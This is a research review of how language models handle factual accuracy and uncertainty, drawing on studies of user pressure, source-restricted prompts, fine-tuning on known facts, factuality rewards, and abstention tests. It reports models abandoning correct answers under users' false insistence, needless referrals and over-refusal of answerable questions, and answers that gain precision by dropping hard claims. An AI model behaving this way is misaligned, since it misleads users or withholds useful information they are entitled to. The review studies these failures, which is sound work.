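Whether a model should have withdrawn a claim is harder to judge when the user wants advice. Models referred the user to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies about health advice, but in only 6% of replies to factual questions overall. A referral may be sensible, but it can also deprive the user of useful information. One model suggested common painkillers for frequent migraines, then withdrew the advice when challenged and told the user to see a doctor.

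Giving a model evidence does not always help it resist user pressure. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 770 statements from US government climate assessments, which carry expert confidence levels. The models had to identify each statement's confidence level while the user insisted on a wrong one. The table shows their accuracy when the user claimed that other researchers agreed. Each column adds material to the one before.

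| Model | Statement only | Plus evidence | Plus research gaps | Plus experts' explanation of their confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Gemma and Llama did worse when given evidence and a list of research gaps. Koneru and colleagues suggest that uncertainty alone makes it easier for a model to adopt the user's view. All four models did best when they also saw the experts' explanation. The scores in the last column are still poor, given that the explanation often names the correct level and always answering "high" would have scored 54%. The user's message also told the model to rate the statement accordingly, so some models may simply have been following that instruction.

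Disputes may be especially risky on niche topics. In an experiment described in University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026), seven older models were given repeated false statements during long conversations, and all seven were more likely to accept those about obscure subjects.

### Can relying on established sources preserve their mistakes?

One objection to the remedy is that established sources are sometimes wrong. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. A model that kept strictly to established sources would have endorsed these practices before the trials and left out the doctors who doubted them. It might have continued to do so afterwards, while older texts still outnumbered newer ones. Because the collection includes only overturned practices, it does not show how often established practices turn out to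 be wrong, or that a model would do better by siding with dissenters.

A model can avoid much of this problem by reporting both the consensus and how firmly the evidence supports it. For example, it could say that most doctors recommend a treatment but no large trial has tested it. This gives the established view due weight without treating it as certain.

However, a practice can be widely accepted without strong evidence. Tayebi Arasteh gave nearly all the overturned practices a "high" evidence grade to reflect their apparent standing before the trials. A model that judged strength in the same way would have presented them as close to certain. Reporting the strength of a consensus therefore helps only if the model judges it by features of the underlying studies, such as their number, size and design.

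ClimateX suggests that models working from memory are poor at judging how confident experts are in a claim, but that they can often find a published rating when one exists. When there is no rating, a model could describe the evidence instead. "Three small trials found a benefit" is easier for a reader to check than "medium confidence", and it remains true if a larger trial later finds no benefit.

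## Does keeping a model to well-established material make it more accurate?

On most subjects, established claims are more likely to be true than new or little-tested ones, though they are sometimes wrong. An answer limited to established claims should therefore contain a smaller share of errors. The model may not be getting more facts right, however, because it can also reduce its share of errors by leaving out difficult facts.

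### Recall, replacement and omission

Telling a model to keep to well-established material could raise its measured accuracy in three ways. The model could recall a correct fact that it has learned but would otherwise have missed. It could replace a hard claim with an easy one, such as giving a scientist's nationality instead of describing their latest result. It could also omit the hard claim without replacing it.

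Suppose a user asks about a new treatment, and the model's answer has ten claims. Six are established, each with a 95% chance of being true, and four come from the frontier of research, each with a 50% chance. On average, 5.7 of the established claims and two of the frontier claims will be true, for a precision of 77%. The table shows how each mechanism would change this answer. The row for better recall assumes that the frontier claims become 70% likely to be true.

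| Change to the answer | Claims | True, on average | False, on average | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 77% |
| Better recall of the frontier facts | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 85% |
| Four more established claims replace the frontier claims | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Omission of the frontier claims | 6 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 95% |

Omission and replacement give the highest precision without making any single claim more reliable. Both remove two false claims but also two true ones, which may be the ones the user wanted. Removing all four is worse for a researcher who can check the claims than for a patient who cannot.

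Short factual questions help to distinguish better recall from omitting difficult claims or replacing them with easier ones. The question determines which fact the model has to give, so the model cannot choose an easier one, and a rise in accuracy suggests better recall. In a long answer, a drop in the number of true claims shows that the model has left some out. It is harder to detect that the model has replaced difficult claims with easier ones, because the number of true claims may even rise.

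No published study appears to isolate the effect of restricting a model to well-established material on niche, emerging or contested topics. Liu and colleagues came close when they tested detailed rules on contested questions, but those rules combined this restriction with other instructions. Less direct evidence comes from prompts that name a trusted source, requests for accurate summaries, and training that favours facts a model already knows.

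### Prompts that name a trusted source

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, which includes much of Wikipedia. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking models for information from Wikipedia makes them draw on those passages. They added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and gave the models no documents or search tool.

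The QUIP-Score was devised to measure this effect. It is the percentage of a response's overlapping 25-character strings, each about five words long, that appear exactly in Wikipedia. Wikipedia pages scored 99.9%, and a random sample of documents from a large, mixed collection scored 17%.

For most models and question sets, the best Wikipedia prompt raised both overlap and accuracy by roughly 5–15% in relative terms, so the gains in percentage points were often small. The table shows some results for the 2023 version of ChatGPT on Natural Questions (search queries) and TriviaQA (trivia questions).

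| Instruction added to the question | Overlap with Wikipedia, Natural Questions | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% | 77.8% |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3% | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0% | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| Continue from "Here's a direct quote" | 33.8% | 27.6% | 70.1% |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% |
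| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0% | 32.0% | 76.9% |

The named source clearly affected the models' answers, since asking for information from Reddit lowered their overlap with Wikipedia. But accuracy did not closely track overlap. The instruction that raised overlap most also raised accuracy by one point on Natural Questions, but lowered it by about one point on TriviaQA. The prompt containing a promise of a direct quote slightly raised overlap on Natural Questions but lowered accuracy by five points there and by almost eight on TriviaQA.

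The best evidence of improved recall comes from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Its accuracy rose by a relative 21% on Natural Questions and 5% on TriviaQA. Part of the gain could come from the scoring, which required an exact match with a reference answer. A prompt that mentions Wikipedia may lead a model to use the standard form of a name more often.

Overlap is a poor measure of truth. A false sentence can consist entirely of phrases from true articles about other people, and an accurate paraphrase may score close to zero. On the short questions, the score covered only the explanation that followed the answer, so it could rise even if the answer didn't change. In an example from Weller and colleagues, a model had to complete Smokey Bear's slogan, "Only you can prevent forest fires". With the Wikipedia prompt, it answered "Only you can remember", which was still wrong, although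 the explanation overlapped more with Wikipedia than before.

Weller and colleagues found fewer hallucinations in responses with high overlap. They checked 50 responses in each of four bands and found hallucinations in 20% of those with less than 25% overlap, 22% of those with 25–50%, 12% of those with 50–75% and 6% of those with more than 75%. This does not show that making a model quote more makes it more truthful, because quoting and answering correctly are both easier on famous subjects. The prompts also changed overlap too little to move a typical response far along this scale. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT's average overlap stayed within the 25–50% band under every prompt.

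The prompts may help least on niche topics. Using the document counts from Kandpal and colleagues, the researchers found that ChatGPT's overlap with Wikipedia was higher for facts that appear in more documents. This relationship was stronger with the Wikipedia prompt. The comparison measured overlap, not accuracy, so it does not show whether the prompt made answers about obscure subjects more or less truthful.

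Naming other sources gave similar results. When the prompt referred to PubMed, a database of medical research, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 49.6% on one set of medical questions and from 53.3% to 54.0% on another. On US tax cases, a prompt naming the tax code raised overlap from 4.4% to 13.3%, but accuracy only from 52% to 55%.

Nobody appears to have published a replication on current models. A follow-up, *Verifiable by Design* (2024), trained models to quote from their pretraining data, but it also used the QUIP-Score, which measures quotation rather than accuracy. In the original experiments, larger models responded more strongly to the prompts, so the effect on overlap could be greater today. The effect on accuracy could just as well be smaller if newer models already recall what they have learned without such prompts.

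*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) trained a model to write answers using only a given list of claims. When the list came from retrieved documents, the model's score on a set of ambiguous questions rose from 52.5% to 61.5%. This method is stricter than a prompt, but it requires a list without contradictions, so someone would have to settle a contested question before the model could write about it.

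### Overbroad summaries of research

A model summarising a study also has to stay within a source, and it can go beyond that source without inventing facts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for summaries that stated a study's conclusions more broadly than the original text. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, based on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals.

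They counted a summary as broadening a result if it turned a finding about particular patients into a claim about a whole group, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but found no effect on their body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the dose, the duration and the comparison.

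The researchers then tested whether a better prompt would help. They tried a simple request for a summary, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows the percentage of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained at least one broad conclusion. Only 20% of the original abstracts contained one.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
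|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made every model except Claude more likely to overgeneralise. Across the whole study, it multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to about 66%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.1 to 3.3. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to do so, but they did not test this. Summary length could also explain the result, because longer summaries have more chances to contain a broad statement and the analysis did not adjust for length.

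Other comparisons suggest that the problem is avoidable. When experts summarized the same medical articles for doctors, their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Turning off most of the randomness in the models' output reduced those odds by 76%.

The study measured faithfulness to the text, not truth. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counted as broadening, even where other research would justify the present tense. The researchers also tried only one accuracy prompt, and it did not mention well-established material. Still, the results show a risk in telling a model to leave out uncertain details. If the model drops the dose, the duration and the type of patient, the remaining claim is simpler and looks more settled, but the evidence for it is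 weaker. This matters most for emerging topics, where a finding may rest on a single trial.

*Generics in science communication* (2026), a later survey, found that models rated scientific conclusions more highly than both laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred general statements, such as "exercise improves memory", for reporting science, whereas people clearly disliked them. Models may broaden findings because they overrate how credible such statements are.

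### Training on facts that a model already knows

Developers can also restrict the facts used in post-training, usually to those the model can already answer correctly. These facts are often well established, but not always.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of training on unknown facts. They used one of Google's PaLM 2 models and short questions about people, places, companies and creative works. Before training, they put each question to the model many times, with ten different sets of worked examples, and sorted the facts by its answers:

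- **Highly known:** the model's top answer was always right.
- **Maybe known:** its top answer was sometimes right.
- **Weakly known:** its top answer was never right, but random sampling sometimes produced the right one.
- **Unknown:** it never gave the right answer.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal numbers of questions from a single category, or on the natural mix, and tested every copy on new questions. The table compares stopping training at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, with continuing for 50 passes.

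| Facts used for training | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

After long training on facts it didn't already know, the model missed almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before. It learned these facts more slowly than ones it already knew, so most of the harm came late in training, and stopping early largely prevented it.

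In further experiments with different mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model learns unfamiliar facts amounting to a tenth of its training set, its accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points. Learning the same number of examples that match what it already knows raises accuracy by about 0.7 points. The pattern also held, more weakly, for kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. The researchers infer that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to give answers that its own knowledge does not support.

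However, training a model only on the facts it knows best can leave it worse at using what it only partly knows. A model trained only on highly known facts answered 60.1% of the maybe-known test questions correctly, compared with 69.9% for one trained on maybe-known facts. Both did almost equally well on highly known questions. The experiment used one model and short answers, and it tested the choice of training data rather than instructions given to a trained model.

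Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model learns from unfamiliar examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In one version, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the second model tended to split its guesses between B and C. It had learned the usual pattern of answers to unfamiliar questions and fell back on it when it didn't have the answer.

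This may explain why detailed training answers can cause hallucinations. If the examples include precise dates for people unfamiliar to the model, it learns to supply precise dates for other unfamiliar people. It should learn to give only an outline for such people if the examples do.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in long answers. When they gave Llama 2 7B access to retrieved documents, the share of true claims in its biographies rose from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then fine-tuned the model on these better biographies and tested it without the documents. The share was 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for a version trained on biographies the model had written from memory. Training the model to prefer the document-based biographies to its own lowered the share to 23.5%, with 34.9 false claims per biography. More accurate training text made the model less accurate because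 the model could imitate the detail without having the knowledge behind it.

### Rewarding true claims in long answers

Preference learning trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used it to favour answers with a higher share of true claims. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and scored them automatically in one of two ways. The first score was the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. For the second, which used no outside source, they turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times and measured how often the most common answer came up.

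Lin and colleagues combined similar training with ordinary post-training, which rewards helpful answers. Their method, FLAME, first identifies requests that call for facts. For those, it trains the model on answers written from its own knowledge and then rewards accuracy as well as helpfulness. The table gives average results for Llama 2 models. Tian and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues tested one with 70 billion.

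| Task and training | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biographies (Tian and colleagues)** | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Prefer claims that Wikipedia supports | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| Prefer claims the model is confident about | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |
| **Medical questions (Tian and colleagues)** | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
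| Prefer claims that Wikipedia supports | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Prefer claims the model is confident about | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |
| **Biographies (Lin and colleagues)** | | | |
| Reward helpfulness only | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Reward accuracy only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Rewarding Wikipedia-supported claims reduced errors without reducing the number of true claims, so the model cannot have improved only by leaving claims out. It may have recalled more, or it may have replaced difficult facts with easy ones, such as a famous person's profession, and we can't tell which from the counts. Rewarding confidence is closer to telling a model to say only what it is sure of. In the biographies, rewarding confidence reduced false claims by 3.1 per answer and true claims by 0.9.

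People who checked a sample of answers from an earlier Llama model confirmed the improvement. They judged 58% of the facts in the model's biographies correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 85% after the Wikipedia-based training. The answers also became plainer and less conversational. The gains were smaller when the researchers started from a finished chatbot. False claims per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1, but on medical questions false claims fell only from 5.5 to 5.3.

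Lin and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for accuracy made about 11 fewer false claims per biography than one rewarded only for helpfulness, but also nearly five fewer true ones. On general requests, an automatic judge preferred its answers to the other model's only 41% of the time. FLAME, which rewards both, kept the true claims and won 51% of these comparisons, but more than half of the claims in its biographies were still false.

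These tests provide little evidence about niche topics. Tian and colleagues chose well-known people and common medical conditions, all with Wikipedia pages. Lin and colleagues used the same 183 people as FActScore but reported only averages, even though FActScore had found much lower precision for obscure people. Lin and colleagues describe one obscure person, the actress Marianne McAndrew. The model trained only for helpfulness wrote a detailed biography of her with many errors, while FLAME wrote a shorter one with fewer errors.

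Kang and colleagues come closest to testing this on niche topics, because they compared results across levels of familiarity. They trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, rewarding it two points for each true claim and deducting three for each false one. A claim therefore raises the score on average only if it is more than 60% likely to be true, so the model would score best by leaving out the 50% frontier claims in the earlier example.

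Checking every claim during training would have been slow, so the researchers used a second model to estimate the rewards. This reward model could also make mistakes about unfamiliar subjects. It learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores when they trained it on answers from GPT-3.5, which contained facts unfamiliar to the reward model. Training it on answers from Llama 2 itself, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false, taught it to score them low.

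| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on Llama 2's own answers | 64% | 80% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the cautious reward model led to fewer false claims at every level of familiarity and at least as many true ones. Answers about unfamiliar works became vaguer. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show by Jim Henson, the ordinary model invented a furry yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy, while the cautiously trained one described a series of short films with puppets. Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by how many errors the original model made about a subject, not by how few documents discuss it. They also trained a separate model for each task, so the method might work less well in a general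 chatbot.

### Keeping useful detail

Later work treats the loss of detail as a problem to solve. If training rewards only the share of true claims, a model can score well by saying very little, as *Only Say What You Know* (2026) points out in describing why developers add other rewards. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses this formula:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that evidence supports. R is 1 if another model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on overall quality.

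When developers choose λ, they decide how many errors to accept for an extra true claim. In the ten-claim example, that choice determines which answer earns the higher reward. If we use the average counts and leave out R, the first term is 0.70 for the full answer and 0.81 for the answer without frontier claims. The second term is higher for the full answer, which has two more true claims. With natural logarithms, the full answer earns the higher reward only if λ is above about 0.44.

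A reward for detail can still favour replacing important facts with easy ones, since any true claim counts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by aiming for both a high share of true claims and coverage of the facts a good answer should contain. By this measure, a biography of a scientist would lose credit for leaving out the discovery that made them famous, however many easy facts it included.

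*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to meet a chosen level of accuracy, using examples from which just enough low-confidence content has been removed to reach that level. The resulting model gave more information than competing methods at the same level. The strictest setting was meant to exclude every unverified claim, but only 23.6% of the model's answers met that standard. None of the competing methods' answers did.

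A model can also make a claim less specific instead of dropping it, for example by writing "in the 1920s" when it is unsure of the year. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) explores this approach, using confidence scores from 0 to 100 for individual statements. The approach could suit niche topics, where a model often knows the outline but not the details. It would help less with outdated facts, because the model may be highly confident in the old answer.

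Training that checks claims against reference texts has a similar weakness on emerging topics. If the reference text is older than the latest change, a correct new claim counts as false, and the training teaches the model to leave it out. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their Wikipedia-based method may also not suit niche fields, where good reference texts are hard to find. On contested topics, marking each claim as true or false can penalise a serious minority view because the chosen source does not support it.

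## Does asking a model to admit uncertainty reduce its errors?

The second part of the remedy is for the model to express uncertainty, and the simplest way to get it to do so is to ask. In tests, asking has reduced wrong answers, sometimes by a lot, but it can also reduce correct ones. Leading models still answered too often when mistakes carried a high penalty. Nearly all of this evidence is about models declining to answer short questions, not flagging individual claims as uncertain.

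### What developers ask for

OpenAI (2025) describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The version of 27 October 2025 ranks five outcomes, from best to worst:

1. A right answer, stated confidently
2. A right answer with a hedge
3. No answer
4. A wrong answer with a hedge
5. A wrong answer, stated confidently

Kalai and colleagues, citing the December 2025 version, call the ranking vague because it orders the outcomes without specifying how much worse one is than another. A penalty of either 0.1 or 9 points for a wrong answer would fit the ranking. A model should answer whenever it is more than 9% likely to be right under the smaller penalty, but only when it is more than 90% likely under the larger one.

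Scoring all five outcomes shows when a model should hedge. Suppose a plain correct answer scores 1, a hedged correct answer 0.8, an abstention 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a plain wrong answer −1. The model then scores best on average by abstaining when its chance of being right is below about 38%, hedging between 38% and 71%, and answering plainly above that. Different scores would change these thresholds. SimpleQA can't test this because its grader ignores hedges.

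The Spec's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. The need is greater when the model is less certain or a mistake would do more harm. Some of the examples resemble niche and emerging topics:

- **A rarely printed fact:** An MD5 hash is a string of characters calculated from a piece of text. Many programming tutorials print the hash of "hello", so the model may state it. For the hash of "gremlin", it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can calculate it.
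- **A changing fact:** Asked for the population of Paraguay, the model should search the web instead of quoting the 2022 census.
- **An unconfirmed explanation:** Asked why one company wants to buy another, the model should describe what reports suggest and add that neither company has confirmed it. Replying only that it is hard to say counts as a failure.

By default, OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty in everyday words such as "I think" instead of percentages, and to give round figures for uncertain quantities. Users and developers can override this rule, even implicitly, because it has the lowest level of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec.

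OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec several times. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

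In earlier system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, Anthropic similarly asked Claude to add a warning to answers about very obscure subjects. The instruction could work only if Claude recognised that a subject was obscure.

Published guidance shows how a developer wants its models to behave, but the models may not follow it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Developers also have reasons to limit warnings. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it listed fewer unnecessary caveats among the improvements.

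OpenAI tested how well its models comply with the Spec using 596 prompts that cover 225 parts of the document (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking grades each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The test averages fewer than three prompts per part, so it provides little evidence about any single rule. The overall figures also measure compliance rather than accuracy, so they don't show whether the rule on uncertainty reduces wrong answers.

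### Stating the cost of a mistake

A clearer test is to ask the same model the same questions with and without an instruction. Kalai and colleagues did this with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition, they asked each question alone. In the others, they added a scoring rule that specified how much credit the model would get for abstaining.

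The researchers used four scoring rules, equivalent to penalties of zero, one, three and nine points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of zero, the prompt told the model to make its best guess. With a penalty of three, abstaining earned 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so answering was worthwhile only if the model was more than 75% confident. The researchers described credit for abstaining because they considered it simpler to understand than a penalty. A small comparison suggested that either wording gave similar results.

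The table shows net scores, which correspond to a penalty of one. The last two columns add the consistency check described earlier, in which the model abstains if two of its answers disagree.

| Model | Question only | Scoring rule stated | Consistency check, no rule stated | Rule and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
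| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's net score, by 20 points for Grok 4 but only three for Gemini 3 Pro. A net score can rise because a model gives fewer wrong answers or more right ones, but accuracy under the zero-penalty rule helps to separate the two. GPT-5 got 50% right when told to guess under that rule. If it got no more than 50% right when it lost a point for each wrong answer, its net score of 18 means that at most 32% of its responses were wrong, compared with 44% when it saw only the question. On the same assumption, Grok 4's error rate fell from 47% to at most 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28% to at most 25%.

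This reasoning does not show whether Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer errors. Without any instruction, it declined about a third of the questions, and telling it to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. A rule that favours answering above 50% confidence could therefore have made it answer some questions it would otherwise have declined.

At the larger penalties of three and nine, all four models had negative scores, so each would have done better by declining every question. A score falls below zero if more than a quarter of the answers given are wrong at a penalty of three, or more than a tenth at a penalty of nine. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

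Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. A model may have overestimated its chance of being right, or it may have estimated that chance reasonably but failed to apply the rule, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. The stated rule could also have helped considerably and still left the score below zero, since GPT-5's answers to the unmodified questions would have scored about −83 with a penalty of three.

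Telling a model to guess shows how many errors its abstentions prevent and how many correct answers they lose. When Kalai and colleagues told the smaller GPT-5 model from their comparison with o4-mini to guess, its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right. Most of its abstentions had therefore prevented an error. Claude Opus 4.5 lost more correct answers per abstention. Assuming it answered every question when told to guess, it gained about nine correct answers for every 33 questions it had previously declined.

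Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how serious a mistake would be for them, but a developer could state this on their behalf. The experiment suggests that current wording can move a model towards the desired behaviour, although stating a threshold of 75% does not guarantee that 75% of its answers will be right.

### Checking whether a model agrees with itself

The consistency check works because invented answers tend to vary. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives a different wrong answer each time it fails. Two attempts will both be right 49% of the time, and the check will make the model abstain almost every other time. Wrong answers nearly disappear, but the chance of a right answer falls from 70% to 49%.

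The table compares the right answers lost on SimpleQA with the wrong answers avoided when the prompt stated no scoring rule. The figures come from rounded published scores.

| Model | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided per 100 questions | Share of answers given that were right, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 53% → 75% |
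| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 55% → 63% |

The check is worthwhile for Gemini 3 Pro if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-5, the threshold is about a quarter. Few uses of a chatbot for factual questions would fall below that.

For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check alone raised the net score more than the stated rule did. For the other two models, the effects were about equal. Using both gave the best result for all four models, although the rule added only two to five points to the check alone. The check also helped at penalties of three and nine. At a penalty of three, the check without a stated rule would have given Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 34, while the rule alone left its score below zero.

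Models told to guess could not abstain without breaking the instruction, so the researchers instead asked each model to choose the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two points. A second attempt therefore helps slightly even when a model must answer.

The check cannot catch an error that a model makes consistently. Of the answers that Claude Opus 4.5 still gave after the check, 37% were wrong. The check also needs three calls to the model, two to answer and one to compare the answers, which matters for models that reason at length before answering. Kalai and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and note that other methods may be more effective or cheaper. They used default settings and didn't control for cost, so the results are better evidence about the check than about which model is best.

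### Tests that reward refusing everything

Telling a model to abstain when it is unsure can raise its test score without making it better at judging when to abstain. If every question in a test calls for abstention, a model that always refuses gets a perfect score. A good test therefore needs both questions the model should answer and questions it should decline.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, ran two tests on three old OpenAI models. Only one test mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. In that test, each model received 50 questions, ten of which could be answered from the accompanying text. The models should have abstained on the other 40, because the text was missing, lacked the answer or contained two contradictory answers, or because the prompt demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question.

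Hintsanen compared two methods, an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient and an automatic gate that blocked poorly supported answers. In the table, both correct answers and correct abstentions count as successes. The result in the last row follows from the design of the test.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Gate only | 76% | 80% | 82% |
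| Instruction only | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Instruction and gate | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Refusing every question | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Refusing every question would have scored better than all three unaided models, and at least as well as the gate on two of them. The instruction did better than refusing everything. It eliminated unwarranted answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, though each then declined one of the ten questions it should have answered. With only ten such questions, the true rate of needless refusals could be from under 1% to about 45%. Adding the gate to the instruction improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's result by one question and did not change the other two models' totals.

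The other test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, the collection about common misconceptions, with no accompanying text. Any response other than an abstention counted as an error, even if it was true. The unaided models answered every question, so they scored zero. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored 100% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62%.

As Hintsanen states, these scores show how reliably each model obeyed the instruction, not how truthful it was. A model would have lost a point for correctly explaining that people use their whole brain. A model that performed perfectly on this test would be useless to someone who wants accurate answers from its memory.

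The difference between 100% and 62% still shows, as *Head-to-Tail* did, that the same instruction can work much better on one model than on another. Hintsanen tried only one wording, so another prompt might narrow the gap.

### Why stable answers can pass a check

Hintsanen's gate shows how a consistency check can fail when sources conflict. It combines three measures, each from 0 to 1. A is the level of agreement among three answers. P is the similarity between answers to the original question and a reworded version. C is the share of important words in the answer that also appear in the supplied text. The gate calculates a support deficit:

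S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. If two sources give different dates for an event, for example, the model might choose the same one every time. Its answers then agree with one another and share words with the text, so the gate detects little wrong. The lowest values that Hintsanen reports for conflicting sources are 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C. Even combined, these values give a deficit of 0.54, which is just low enough to pass.

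GPT-4o mini answered all ten conflicting-source questions without the instruction or the gate. It answered seven with the gate and none with the instruction. Asking the model to consider the evidence worked better here than measuring the stability of its answers. But Hintsanen counted only abstentions as correct, so the test does not show whether the model could have explained the conflict, as a good answer on a contested topic would. Liu and colleagues' prompts, which asked models to hedge and describe conflicts in longer reports, had much smaller measured effects.

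The gate has the opposite problem when a model answers from memory. With no supplied text, C is zero, so A and P must add up to at least 1.35 out of 2 for an answer to pass. P depends on word overlap, so two accurate explanations can score poorly if they are worded differently. The gate blocked 98–100% of the answers in the TruthfulQA test, which looks like success only because the test counted every answer as an error.

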